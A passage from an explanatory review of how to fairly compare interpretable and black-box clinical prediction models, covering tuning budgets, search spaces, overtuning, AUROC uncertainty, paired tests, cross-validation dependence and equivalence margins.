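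Readers often can't tell which type of model had the advantage in tuning. *Machine Learning Models for Parkinson Disease* reviewed 113 studies and found that 44 did not report how they had tuned their models. Only five of those 44 used a regression with few or no settings to adjust, which would explain the omission. Another 31 studies tuned by trial and error, 27 used grid search and one used random search. Christodoulou and colleagues found similar gaps in reporting in their earlier review.

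### How much different models gain

*A comparison of hyperparameter tuning procedures for clinical prediction models* (Dunias et al., 2024) found that the choice among several tuning methods made little difference to AUROC on simulated patients with eight predictors. The study fitted three kinds of penalised regression and a random forest to samples of 193 to 1,834 patients, then measured each model's accuracy on 100,000 new simulated patients.

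The choice of tuning method made a large difference to calibration, especially in small samples and when the outcome was rare. The popular one-standard-error rule, which selects the simplest model whose cross-validation score is within one standard error of the best, gave the worst results. For a penalised regression, this rule means a stronger penalty, which pulls every patient's predicted risk towards the average. Ordinary five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation did best, and repeating it many times brought no clear benefit.

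The choice of tuning rule usually has little effect on a comparison of AUROCs, but it can distort a comparison of calibration. If a team tunes its regression with the one-standard-error rule and its forest in the ordinary way, the regression may look badly calibrated for reasons unrelated to its interpretability.

Dunias and colleagues compared tuning methods only with each other, so their results do not show how much tuning improves a model over its default settings. They also generated the outcomes from a logistic regression without nonlinear terms or interactions, so the data had no extra structure for a random forest to model, however well they tuned it.

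*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of 16 models, including an EBM and linear models, on 51 general data sets. The researchers tried one default setting and 200 random ones for nearly every model, and scored each setting with eight-fold cross-validation. They ranked the models separately with default settings, with the best setting found, and with a weighted average of several settings of the same model.

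CatBoost ranked first when each model used its best single setting. LightGBM and two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, overtook it when each model could average several settings. On the smaller data sets, the foundation model TabPFN 2 led by a wide margin, and foundation models did well there even without tuning.

The best available black box therefore depends on the tuning procedure. A study that uses CatBoost with one tuned setting and a study that uses an averaged neural network measure the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model against different black boxes. The data sets in this benchmark are not specifically clinical, and several of the researchers helped to develop models in the ranking, including RealMLP and TabPFN 2. They reduced the risk of favouring their own models by agreeing the settings with the developers of the other models where possible.

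A large gain from tuning does not by itself show that a model is good. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, discuss tunability, the difference between a model's best possible score and its score with reference settings, such as the defaults. A model with badly chosen defaults has high tunability, and so does a model that starts well and becomes excellent, so a reader comparing two models needs their scores as well as their gains.

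None of these studies measured how much a GAM gains from tuning on clinical data compared with boosted trees. The evidence suggests that tuning barely changes the AUROC of a penalised regression, while a bad setting can greatly reduce that of a neural network. If boosted trees respond to tuning more like a neural network, tuning both them and the GAM too little will usually underestimate the accuracy lost by choosing the GAM.

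### An ensemble against a single readable model

Comparing a single regression with a black box that averages dozens of tuned models may be unfair.

If a hospital already accepts a black box, averaging the predictions of many black boxes loses no further interpretability. The accuracy gap is the difference between the best available interpretable model and the best available black box, so the comparison should include such an average if the hospital could run it. In TabArena, the largest gains came from averaging across different kinds of model, and Erickson and colleagues regard these ensembles as the state of the art for tabular data.

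Some interpretable models can also use averaging and remain readable. If one EBM adds 0.6 to the log-odds of death for patients aged 80 and another adds 0.8, their average adds 0.7. Averaging every curve this way still gives one curve per input. An analyst can average the coefficients of logistic regressions in the same way. The averaging is exact only if it is done on log-odds instead of probabilities.

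Averaging can make an EBM too large to read, because the averaged model contains every two-input term that any of its members used. Ten EBMs with ten such terms each could produce a model with 100 surfaces, which is too many for most readers, so the analyst would have to restrict all ten to the same pairs of inputs. Small trees and points scores are less suited to averaging, because the average of several small trees is not a small tree, and averaged points are no longer whole numbers.

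A fair comparison therefore allows averaging for both kinds of model, as far as the interpretable model's required form permits. It should also include the best single black-box model. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the black box predicted more accurately because it used interactions or because averaging made its predictions more stable.

### What an equal budget means

Researchers often say that they gave all models the same tuning budget, but they can mean several things by it.

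The easiest search budget to check is an equal number of tries for every model, which Shaktah et al. and Pham et al. both used. It ignores how long each try takes, so it favours slow models such as neural networks. When there are few tries, it also favours models with few important hyper-parameters. Thirty tries cover the penalty of a regression thoroughly, but they sample only a tiny part of the combinations for a model with nine hyper-parameters.

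Giving each model equal computing time favours fast models. Suppose a regression takes one second to fit, boosted trees take 20 seconds and a neural network takes ten minutes. An hour then allows 3,600 tries for the regression, 180 for the trees and six for the network. The regression benefits only if the analyst uses the time to try different curves and interactions, since trying 3,600 values of one penalty is no better than trying 30. Hardware also matters, because an hour on a powerful graphics processor costs more than an hour on an ordinary computer, and some models can't use the graphics processor at all. Lechner and colleagues treat equal time and an equal number of steps as alternative ways to make a comparison fair.

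For a hospital with one statistician, giving each model equal expert effort may be the most relevant budget, but effort is hard to measure. This budget favours the model the team knows best. It also favours models with good default settings, because the years developers spent finding those defaults do not count towards the team's effort. A regression with carefully chosen curves can take days of work with doctors, while a foundation model may need no tuning.

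Finally, researchers can continue each search until further tries stop improving the score. This best fits the definition of the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model, because it compares what each kind of model can achieve. It favours flexible models whose scores vary widely between settings, and research groups with a lot of computing power. The numbers of tries can then be very unequal without being unfair, because a regression that has stopped improving after 30 tries is not disadvantaged if boosting gets another 500. Dunias and colleagues tried 201 penalties for the simplest regressions, 2,211 combinations for a regression with two penalties, and 80 for the random forest.

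The winner can change with the search budget under any of these definitions. Teja S and colleagues, who compared optimizers (the procedures that adjust a neural network's weights during training), illustrate this with two methods. One is excellent in a narrow range of settings and poor elsewhere, while the other is fairly good almost everywhere. The second wins after a short search but loses to the first after a long one. The researchers measured budgets by the number of settings tried, and their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with computing time.

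### The search space can decide the result

Teja S and colleagues also argue that the definition of a method should include the range of settings to search and the probability of drawing each one. Under this definition, tuning only an optimizer's learning rate and tuning all its settings are two different methods. On their nine tasks, tuning only the learning rate of the Adam optimizer was the most reliable choice, even with a large tuning budget.

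In one of the two large clinical benchmarks, Shaktah and colleagues allowed 50 random tries for each standard model. Their search space for logistic regression had only 42 combinations, made from seven penalty strengths and six limits on the number of iterations. Raising the iteration limit changes nothing once it is high enough for the fitting program to finish, so the search covered little more than seven different models. The search space for LightGBM had seven hyper-parameters and 21,600 combinations.

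Pham and colleagues tried 30 hyper-parameter configurations per task for most models and describe this as a matched budget. The search could vary nine settings for XGBoost, but for logistic regression it could only change the strength of the penalty, remove the penalty, or change the iteration limit. It could not add a curved effect of body temperature or an interaction between age and blood urea, so the regression was a weak baseline and more tries would not have improved it.

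A better search space for the interpretable side would include the choices that affect its accuracy most:

- For a regression, how flexible each curve is, which interactions to include, and whether to add missing indicators, as well as the penalty.
- For an EBM, the number of two-input terms, the learning rate, and the smallest number of patients that may determine one step of a curve.
- For a points score, the number of items and the cut-offs for each measurement.

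A poor search space can hurt a black box's performance too. In Pham and colleagues' benchmark, the XGBoost setting for the minimum amount of data in each branch of a tree ranges from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{5}$ on a logarithmic scale. For the thyroid cancer table, which has only 383 rows, about a quarter of this range rules out every possible split. With those values, XGBoost predicts the same risk for everybody, and a random search would waste seven or eight of its 30 tries on them. This may be one reason why XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.946 on that table, against 0.990 for LightGBM, whose search space had no such range.

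### Size limits are part of the definition

Some settings determine whether a model is interpretable. If a search can add two-input terms to an EBM without limit, it may find a more accurate model that nobody can read. The analyst therefore has to limit tree depth, terms or points before the search, preferably after asking the doctors who will read the model.

Shaktah and colleagues' search spaces include decision trees too large to interpret and gradient-boosting models simple enough to interpret. Their single decision tree could have a depth of ten or no depth limit, and a tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves, too many to read. Their gradient-boosting model could use trees with a depth of one. Such a tree splits on a single input, so a sum of these trees is a GAM with one curve per input. The gradient-boosting model was the best standard model on four of the twelve tasks. If the search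 chose a depth of one for any of them, the winner on that task was an interpretable model.

*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) tuned every model with 200 trials of Bayesian search, scoring each trial by ten-fold cross-validation. It tested XGBoost, LightGBM and a random forest both as interpretable models, with a maximum depth of two, and as black boxes, with a maximum depth of 10 or 20. A tree of depth two can combine at most two inputs at a time, so a sum of such trees has the same form as an EBM, although it may use many more pairs.

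On California house prices, XGBoost had a typical error of about $45,000 with deep trees and $55,200 with a depth of two. The EBM's error was $48,900. The gap between deep XGBoost and an interpretable model is therefore about $10,300 if that model is shallow XGBoost, but $3,900 if it is the EBM. Shallow XGBoost and the EBM are both limited to two-input terms, and each had 200 hyper-parameter settings tried, so most of the larger gap comes from how shallow XGBoost fits its terms, not from the limit.

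The paper's main table covers ten data sets, which the researchers selected to show where their new interpretable model did well and where it did badly. The best black box beat the EBM on nine of the ten. On four, at least one interpretable model, counting the new one, beat every black box in the table.

Those four wins are weaker evidence than they look, because the table has eight interpretable entries and only three black boxes, and the lowest of eight test errors benefits more from luck than the lowest of three. The researchers also used a single split into training and test data. On Brazilian house prices, XGBoost's error was 2,529 when the search limited tree depth to two and 4,289 when it limited depth to ten, although a search that allows deeper trees can normally still choose shallow ones. All the outcomes were numerical and the data sets were not specifically clinical, so the study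 is more useful for designing a clinical comparison than for predicting its result.

### Were 30 or 50 tries enough?

In the bell-curve example, going from 30 tries to 50 gains 0.2 standard deviations, and going from 50 to 200 gains 0.5 more. For boosted trees with a standard deviation of 0.010, these gains are 0.002 and 0.005. A search of 30 or 50 tries is therefore enough to detect a large difference between models, but a gap of less than about 0.005 could reverse with a longer search.

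Such budgets are also within the usual range. Erickson and colleagues list 13 earlier benchmarks on general tabular data. Among those that tuned their models and reported the number of tries, that number ranged from 30 to 1,000 per model.

Boosting's median lead of 0.043 on Pham and colleagues' largest tables is too big to be explained by the number of tries. More tries would probably have widened it, since boosting had far more combinations left to explore than the regression. The lead would probably have narrowed if the regression's search space had included curves and interactions, so the main weakness of these benchmarks is what the search was allowed to vary. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* uses a better budget of 200 tries, and its EBM is a stronger interpretable rival than a regression tuned only on its penalty.

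How researchers score each hyper-parameter setting matters, as well as how many settings they try. Nine of the 13 earlier benchmarks used a single validation set. When Erickson and colleagues replaced their cross-validation with a single validation set, every model did much worse, and the rankings shifted in favour of models that already average many component models. Most interpretable models do not do this, so using a single validation set may put them at a disadvantage. An EBM that averages over resamples would be an exception.

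### Preprocessing is tuning too

Before fitting a model, an analyst decides how to fill in missing values, whether to take logarithms of skewed laboratory results, and which rare diagnosis codes to drop. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) treats these choices as hyper-parameters because they affect how well the model predicts.

Many analysts try a few options by hand and keep the one that works best. Sauer and colleagues point out that this is tuning, even if the analyst doesn't see it that way, and that papers often don't report it. For example, three ways to fill in missing values, with or without missing indicators, with or without logarithms, and with three thresholds for rare codes make 36 combinations. If an analyst tries all 36 for one model and none for the other, the first model has an unreported advantage.

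Using the same preprocessing for every model isn't necessarily fair either. Taking the logarithm of a laboratory value keeps the patients in the same order, so a decision tree can make the same splits. But the logarithm can turn a logistic regression's poor fit into a good one. Shaktah and colleagues coded missing numbers as −9, which suited trees better than regression. Each model should therefore be able to use the preprocessing that suits it, provided all models start from the same raw columns.

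An analyst who fills in missing values with an average, or uses any other calculation across patients, has to redo the calculation in each fold using only the training patients. The analyst can take logarithms once for the whole dataset, because each patient's result depends only on that patient's own value.

TabArena uses preprocessing specific to each model but does not create new columns, a step that Erickson and colleagues acknowledge could improve the results and change the ranking. New columns may matter a great deal for hospital data. For example, a doctor might suggest adding the ratio of two laboratory values, which would give a regression an interaction that boosted trees might learn without the added column.

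### Rules for fair tuning

These results suggest some rules for a study that wants to measure the accuracy price:

1. **Set the limits on the interpretable model first.** Decide on the largest number of terms, points or leaves with the people who will read it, and keep to that number during the search.
2. **Give each model a search space written by someone who knows it well.** Include curves, interactions and preprocessing for the interpretable models. Afterwards, check whether the best setting lies at the edge of its range, which would suggest that the range was too narrow. In Dunias and colleagues' study, this happened in fewer than 0.2% of cases for the upper limit of each penalty.
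3. **Use the same patients, folds and measure for every search.** Ordinary five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation is a sensible choice, and the one-standard-error rule is a risky one if the study will compare calibration.
4. **Start with the default setting, and continue until the scores level off.** Report the number of tries and the computing time for each model, including anything tried by hand.
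5. **Write the plan down before seeing any results, and leave the test patients out of every choice.** *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* (2022) shows why this matters. The researchers invented a prediction method that they did not expect to perform any better than existing ones, and then showed how easily questionable choices made it look superior to well-established competitors.
6. **Plot performance against budget for every model.** The horizontal axis shows the number of tries or the hours of computing, and the vertical axis shows the expected best score.

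The plot needs no extra model fits if the researchers used random search and kept the score of every try. With $N$ scores sorted from lowest, $v_1$, to highest, $v_N$, the expected best of $n$ random draws from them is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}\right]$$

The calculation uses the earlier formula with the observed scores in place of $F$. Suppose that five settings scored 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. With two draws, the probabilities that each score is the best are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the expected best is 0.808, compared with 0.800 for one draw. Repeating the calculation for each number of draws $n$ gives the whole curve. Teja S and colleagues use this approach and recommend collecting many more scores than the largest $n$ of interest. The calculation doesn't work for Bayesian search, because each try depends on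 the ones before it.

If both curves are flat at the right-hand edge of the plot, the gap between them estimates how much accuracy the interpretable model gives up on the validation data. If the black box's curve is still rising, its best score so far is only a lower estimate of what it can achieve. If the curves cross, as they do after six tries in the invented example, the better choice depends on how much tuning the hospital can do.

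## Why small validation and test sets make differences hard to read

Even a fair search can pick the wrong model, because every score comes from a limited number of patients. The search might have chosen different settings with another sample of validation patients, and the same two models might have ranked in the opposite order on another test set.

### Luck in the validation scores

Suppose an analyst tries 50 settings for boosted trees. On unlimited new patients, the AUROCs of these settings would have a standard deviation of 0.006. Chance in the validation sample adds independent noise to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The validation scores therefore have a standard deviation of

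$$\sqrt{0.006^2+0.008^2}=0.010$$

As in the earlier example of boosted trees, the best of 50 settings looks 0.022 better than the average one. But only 36% of the variance in the scores (0.006² / 0.010²) comes from real differences between settings, so on new patients that setting is only about 0.008 better on average. The other 0.014 of its apparent advantage was due to chance.

This can reverse a comparison. In the earlier invented example, the best of 50 boosting settings scored 0.817 and the best of 50 logistic regression settings scored 0.809, although the average boosting setting was worse (0.795 against 0.805). If real differences between settings accounted for 36% of the variance in scores for both models, the chosen logistic regression would score 0.807 on new patients and the chosen boosted trees 0.803.

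Adding validation patients helps more than searching longer. With four times as many patients, the noise halves to 0.004, and the best of 50 settings appears 0.016 better than average but is actually 0.011 better. With the original patients and 500 settings, the best setting is also 0.011 better than average, but it appears 0.030 better.

### Overtuning

A longer search helps on average in this example, but a single search can still go wrong. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define overtuning as ending with a setting that predicts new cases worse than one that had led the search earlier. An invented search shows how they measure it:

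| Best setting so far | Validation AUROC | AUROC on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Try 1 (the default) | 0.790 | 0.780 |
| Try 8 | 0.805 | 0.792 |
| Try 31 | 0.812 | 0.786 |

The search ends with try 31, which is 0.006 worse on new patients than try 8. Try 8 had gained 0.012 over the default, so overtuning lost half of the possible gain. If the loss is larger than the whole gain, the final setting is worse than the first one tried.

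Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of hyper-parameter searches, which were not specifically clinical. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and about 10% ended with a setting worse than the first or default one. Both figures exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while two showed it in more than half of their searches.

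One collection allowed a closer look at the causes. It contained 14,400 searches of 500 random settings each, on ten data sets with yes/no outcomes. The table converts the researchers' estimates into odds:

| Change | Odds of overtuning multiplied by |
|---|---|
| CatBoost instead of penalised logistic regression | 5.0 |
| XGBoost instead of penalised logistic regression | 3.8 |
| Neural network instead of penalised logistic regression | 3.3 |
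| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one validation set | 0.75 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of one validation set | 0.62 |
| 1,000 rows instead of 500 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 rows instead of 500 | 0.53 |

Boosted trees were fairly robust to overtuning in two of the other collections, where neural networks were more prone to it.

The same searches show that small validation sets distort a comparison between a regression and a black box. The winning validation score overstated performance for both, but by 0.012 more for XGBoost than for penalised regression, and by 0.021 more for CatBoost. These figures average accuracy, AUROC and log loss (the loss that logistic regression minimises), so they are only a rough guide to AUROC. Still, if researchers report the winning validation score as the result, a black box could appear one or two hundredths better than an equally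 good regression.

Testing the models on separate patients removes the bias in favor of the black boxes but leaves a smaller error in the other direction. The chosen setting fell short of the best setting tried by 0.004 more for XGBoost than for the regression, and by 0.007 more for CatBoost. A small validation set can therefore exaggerate the black boxes' advantage in accuracy in a study without a test set and understate it in a study with one.

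Repeated cross-validation is the simplest remedy, although it takes more computing time. Bayesian search led to overtuning slightly more often than random search, but the losses were smaller. Drawing new validation patients for each hyper-parameter setting helped when the search used a single validation set and AUROC. Stopping the search early helped only a little. According to an earlier study that Schneider and colleagues describe, setting aside extra patients for the final choice can do harm because it leaves fewer for the search. None of these remedies covers the preprocessing choices that analysts try by hand, which Sauer and colleagues also count as tuning.

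### How precisely a test set measures AUROC

Separate test patients remove the flattery, but the result still depends on who those patients happen to be. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, describe a standard formula by Hanley and McNeil for this uncertainty. For an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_1$ patients with the outcome and $n_0$ without it, the squared standard error is

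$$SE^2=\frac{1}{n_1}\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)+\frac{1}{n_0}\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right)$$

For a model with an AUROC of 0.80 on a test set of 500 patients, of whom 50 died, the first term is 0.0711/50 = 0.00142 and the second is 0.0267/450 = 0.00006. The standard error, which is the square root of their sum, is 0.038. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it is 0.80 ± 0.075.

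Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 50 deaths. With 4,950 survivors instead of 450, the interval would shrink only from ±0.075 to ±0.074. A study of a rare outcome can therefore have thousands of patients and still give an imprecise estimate of AUROC.

The difference between two models is easier to measure than either AUROC, provided both models predict for the same patients. If the test set happens to include several deaths that nobody could have foreseen, both scores fall together. With a correlation of $r$ between the two AUROC estimates, the standard error of the difference is

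$$SE_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2r\,SE_1SE_2}\approx SE\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If the two models' performance estimates have a correlation of $r=0.9$, the standard error of their difference is 0.038 × 0.447 = 0.017, so the interval for the difference is ±0.034. Testing the models on separate groups of 500 patients would widen it to ±0.107.

A study's power is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. For 80% power, the standard error of the difference must be at most the size of the gap divided by 2.8. The table assumes an AUROC of about 0.80 and an outcome in one patient in ten:

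| Correlation between the AUROC estimates | Interval for the difference with 50 events | Events needed to detect a gap of 0.02 | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | ±0.075 | 1,450 | 14,500 |
| 0.80 | ±0.048 | 580 | 5,800 |
| 0.90 | ±0.034 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 0.95 | ±0.024 | 145 | 1,450 |

Detecting a gap of 0.01 takes four times as many patients. At a correlation of 0.9, the test set alone must include about 11,600 patients, with about 1,160 events among them.

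The number of patients needed to compare two models depends heavily on the correlation between their scores, so researchers should estimate it from pilot data before they fix the size of a study. Emir and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference between 0.82 and 0.80 takes 909 patients with the outcome and 909 without it if the correlation is 0.8, but 2,807 of each if it is 0.3. A regression and a neural network probably agree less than two versions of the same boosted trees, so comparisons between interpretable models and black boxes tend to need more patients.

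This makes some of the gaps on small clinical datasets much less certain. In the benchmark by Pham and colleagues, logistic regression beat boosting by 0.019 on 839 patients with glioma. If a single test set held a tenth of those patients, and half of that tenth had the outcome, the interval for the difference would be about ±0.035, so the regression's lead could easily be due to chance.

### False claims in medical imaging

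In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) estimated how often methods reported as better than others may not be. They examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 medical imaging conference, of which 126 classified images and 221 segmented them (outlined an organ or tumour). More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this with a significance test.

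For each paper, the researchers calculated the probability that the first-ranked method was really no better than the second, given the reported difference and the number of test images. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

The typical classification paper reported that its new model beat the old one by 0.01 in accuracy on 500 test images, or five images. Suppose the two models disagree on 55 images, and the new one is right on 30 of those and the old one on 25. If the models were equally good, the new one would do at least this well nearly 30% of the time. Christodoulou and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of 0.01 requires a test set at least eight times as large, or about 4,000 images.

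They had no access to the models' individual predictions, so they used other data sets to estimate how often two models agree. Their conclusions held across a range of plausible agreement rates. The papers compared new methods with older ones rather than interpretable models with black boxes, but gaps of 0.01 to 0.02 are common in both kinds of comparison.

### Paired tests

DeLong's test is the usual significance test for comparing two AUROCs on the same patients. It gives each patient a score under each model. For a patient who died, the score is the share of survivors whom the model ranked lower, and for a survivor, it is the share of patients who died whom the model ranked higher. In the earlier table of six imaginary patients, patients 1 and 3, who died, score 4/4 and 3/4, and the average of these two scores is the AUROC of 0.875. The test then takes the difference between each patient's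 scores under the two models. If these differences vary little from patient to patient, even a small gap in AUROC is reliable.

The bootstrap gives nearly the same answer by repeated resampling. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) describe *pROC*, a widely used program for both tests. By default, its bootstrap draws 2,000 samples from the test patients with replacement, keeping the numbers with and without the outcome fixed. It recalculates both AUROCs on each sample and uses the standard deviation of their difference across samples as the standard error. Each sample must include the same patients for both models to keep the benefit of the pairing.

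One of their examples, with 141 patients who had bled around the brain, shows how much the pairing matters. They compared the AUROC of a neurological score with AUROCs calculated from smoothed versions of its ROC curve. One differed from the original by 0.051, with a p-value of 0.0006. Another differed by only 0.015, but its p-value was a thousand times smaller because its curve followed the original more closely. A smaller p-value therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger difference.

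Both tests treat the fitted models as fixed. They can show that one regression ranks patients worse than one set of boosted trees, but a different training sample would have produced different models.

Shaktah and colleagues measured only this second source of uncertainty, because they resampled the training patients but always used the same test patients. Their intervals separated TabPFN from the best standard model on all twelve tasks, even though most of the differences were within 0.02. The smallest data set had 788 patients, with 30% (about 236) in the test set. Even if half of those had the outcome, and assuming a correlation of 0.9, the choice of test patients alone would make a difference between two models with AUROCs near 0.80 uncertain by about ±0.025. The choice of test patients matters much less on the largest data sets, which have up to 30,000 test patients.

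### Picking the best of many black boxes

Shaktah and colleagues also chose the best of twelve standard models by its test AUROC, separately for each task. To see what this does, suppose that twelve models are equally good and that the test set adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each AUROC. That much noise remains between models with a correlation of 0.9 when the test set has about 75 events. The highest of the twelve scores will on average be 0.016 above the true value:

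| Equally good models in the test | Average excess of the highest AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.020 |

A study that tests twelve black boxes and one regression on these patients, and reports the best black box, would therefore find it 0.016 more accurate than the regression even when there is no real difference. A significance test between the two does not correct this, because it assumes that the black box was not chosen using the same patients. If the study also tested twelve interpretable models and reported the best one, the two overestimates would roughly cancel.

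Some of TabPFN's ten losses to the best standard model may reflect only the excess in the table. The bias would be smaller than 0.016 if only a few of the twelve models performed nearly as well as the best, and it would be close to zero on the largest test sets.

Reusing a test set does not always give misleading results. Schneider and colleagues cite a study that found little sign of serious overfitting to the public test sets on Kaggle, a site for prediction contests, despite many attempts. But luck can still have a large effect on scores from a hospital test set with 75 events. The safe procedure is to choose the best interpretable model and the best black box on the validation data, then test only those two.

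### Why cross-validation folds are not independent

When data are scarce, researchers often compare models by cross-validation instead of on a single test set. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population, not the error of the one model at hand. That average also suits the question of which kind of model is better.

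The difficulty is working out how certain the result is. With five folds, any two training sets have most of their patients in common, and each test patient helps to train the other four models. If the differences between two models have a variance of $\sigma^2$ in each of $K$ folds, and a correlation of $\rho$ between folds, then

$$\text{true variance of the mean}=\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(K-1)\rho)}{K},\qquad \text{usual estimate}=\frac{\sigma^2\,(1-\rho)}{K}$$

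With five folds and a correlation of 0.2 between folds, the true variance of the mean difference is 0.36σ², but the usual estimate averages 0.16σ². The confidence interval should therefore be 1.5 times as wide as the one a standard paired t-test gives. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 data sets, found that intervals that treat the folds as independent are too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

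In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found 210 studies in high-impact journals that tested differences between folds and described the test clearly. Of these, 97% used a test that assumes the folds are independent. The researchers then simulated comparisons between equally good models, where a sound test should give a significant result 5% of the time. Standard tests gave one about 19% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% of the time after 30 rounds.

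Repeating cross-validation makes the average more stable, but a t-test treats the results from 300 folds as if each came from a separate group of patients, so small chance differences look significant. DeLong's test has the same problem when researchers apply it to pooled cross-validation predictions. On one data set, it gave false positives 21% of the time after one round of cross-validation and 77% after 30 rounds.

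An invalid test doesn't make a finding false, as Zeng and colleagues stress, since a large gap would survive a better test. Two of the alternatives are practical for clinical data:

- The corrected resampled t-test assumes that the correlation between folds equals the share of patients held out, which is 0.2 for five folds. It needs no extra model fits. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true difference 95% of the time on average with five folds, but this varied widely between scenarios. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* is less favourable and reports only about 76% for intervals with the same correction.
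- SHARP, a test that Zeng and colleagues developed, splits the patients into two halves at random and cross-validates within each half, many times over. The two halves share no patients, so the researchers can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. This test had the best overall balance of false positives, power and interval width in their simulations.

SHARP trains every model on less than half of the patients, which is a drawback when measuring how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. Boosted trees often need more patients than a regression to reach their best accuracy, so the test might find no gap where the full data would show one. Zeng and colleagues recommend the corrected t-test when data are scarce.

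Whichever test they use, researchers should use the same folds for both models and analyse the difference in each fold. According to *Comparing Genomic Prediction Models by Means of Cross Validation*, a correlation above 0.8 between two models' fold scores can cut the variance of the estimated difference to a fifth. Cross-validation is still worth doing even though folds overlap. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reports that it reduces the variance of benchmark results surprisingly well, although positively correlated folds provide less information than the same number of independent test sets.

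### Two small clinical studies

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN*, followed 91 patients, 45 of whom developed cognitive impairment. They compared three models with the same ten inputs and the same five folds:

| Model | Mean AUROC ± spread across folds | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.822 ± 0.053 | 0.182 |
| Random forest | 0.787 ± 0.097 | 0.194 |
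| Logistic regression | 0.728 ± 0.086 | 0.221 |

The AUROC gap between the foundation model and the regression is 0.094, several times larger than most gaps on large clinical datasets. But each fold had only about 18 test patients, roughly nine with the outcome and nine without. Pairing each patient who had the outcome with each who didn't gives about 81 pairs, and ranking one more pair correctly raises the fold's AUROC by about 0.012.

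The paper doesn't give the difference in each fold, so calculating an interval for the gap requires assuming how strongly the two models' fold scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, an ordinary paired t-test would give an interval of 0.00 to 0.19, and the corrected test would give −0.05 to 0.23. With a correlation of 0.8, the corrected interval would still reach just below zero. The data are therefore consistent with both a very large advantage for TabPFN and no advantage.

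The regression may have been weaker than it needed to be. The researchers filled in its missing values with training averages, while TabPFN handled missing values directly, and they describe no tuning for any of the models. Stronger evidence is that TabPFN reached 0.742 with a single input, the patient's score on a standard cognitive test, which is higher than the regression reached with all ten. A logistic regression with one input ranks patients by that input, so it would probably have done about as well as TabPFN did with the test score alone. Some of the gap of 0.094 therefore probably comes from fitting the ten-input regression to so few patients.

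Zhou and colleagues cite the small sample as a reason not to claim that TabPFN is superior. They also tested it on patients from a separate international study, where its AUROC fell to 0.742 (0.695 to 0.783). They report no external result for the regression, so the two models cannot be compared on those patients.

Tran's (2025) master's thesis, *Validation of accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, used data on 992 patients with chronic heart failure, 94 of whom died suddenly. In cross-validation, TabPFN predicted sudden cardiac death significantly better than a random forest, XGBoost and CatBoost. On separate test patients, all four models were close to chance and their order had changed.

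If the test set held a fifth of the patients, it contained about 19 sudden deaths, and an AUROC near 0.5 would have an interval of about ±0.14. That is too wide to rank four models, so the test set doesn't show that the cross-validation order was wrong or that its own is right. The thesis compared no interpretable model, so it isn't direct evidence on whether such models are less accurate, but many clinical studies that do report a loss of accuracy have no more events than this.

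### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

Suppose a study tests a points score and boosted trees on 500 patients, 50 of whom died, and both models reach an AUROC of 0.80. The interval for the difference is ±0.034, so boosting could be better by 0.03 even though the study found no significant difference. By the earlier bell-curve calculation, a hospital using the points score would then correctly flag about 45 fewer of 1,000 deaths among 10,000 patients. Zeng and colleagues make the general point that a wide interval around a non-significant result may mean the study had too little power, not that the models are equal.

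To show that two models are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still be unimportant. They have to choose it before they see the results, because afterwards they would be tempted to pick a margin just wide enough to contain the interval estimated for the difference.

The margin should depend on how a loss of accuracy would affect patients. In the same hospital, a fall in AUROC from 0.81 to 0.80 corresponds to about 15 fewer patients correctly flagged out of the 1,000 with the outcome, and a fall from 0.82 to 0.80 corresponds to about 30 fewer. Doctors and patients can discuss whether missing 15 more patients is acceptable in return for a model whose faults they can see and correct. Missing a case of sepsis is worse than missing a patient who would have benefited from a reminder call, so the margin for sepsis should be smaller.

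With a margin of 0.01, the interval for the accuracy price can lead to several conclusions:

| 95% interval for the price | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.004 to 0.006 | Any loss is too small to matter |
| 0.002 to 0.008 | There is a loss, but it is too small to matter |
| 0.015 to 0.040 | There is a loss large enough to matter |
| −0.010 to 0.034 | The study cannot tell |

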